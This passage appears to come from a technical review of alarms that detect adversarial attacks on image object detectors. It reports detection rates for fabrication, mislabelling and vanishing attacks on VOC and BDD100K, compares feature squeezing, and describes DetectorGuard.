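These scores make the method look more useful against vanishing attacks than it is. A practical alarm has to work with few false alarms. When Görnhardt and colleagues set the threshold so that the method flagged 5% of clean VOC images, it caught 83.9% of the fabrication attacks and 81.9% of the mislabelling attacks, but only 1.7% of the vanishing attacks, less than the 5% that random flagging would have caught. On BDD100K, the shares were 62.3%, 47.6% and 1.9%. On VOC, the method started to recognise vanishing attacks only when it flagged about 10% of clean images.

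An older method called feature squeezing did better on vanishing attacks. It compares the detector's predictions for the original image with those for simplified copies, such as copies with fewer brightness levels. On VOC, it scored 83.5 for vanishing, compared with 70.6 for the codewords, but only 82.1 for fabrication and 80.9 for mislabelling. It also needed three times as much computation. Developers might therefore choose different alarms depending on whether they are more worried about missed pedestrians or false braking.

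The attacks in all these tests targeted only the detection loss and did not try to keep the codewords' digits consistent. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could do both, because gradients can pass through the decoding step. The measured rates therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the check or ignore it.

DetectorGuard's second network looks for evidence of the object itself, so the alarm can go off even when the attacked detector labels the object as background with complete confidence. The proof covers only patches, but the developers suggest that the same design could work for faint whole-image perturbations if it used a classifier that resists them.
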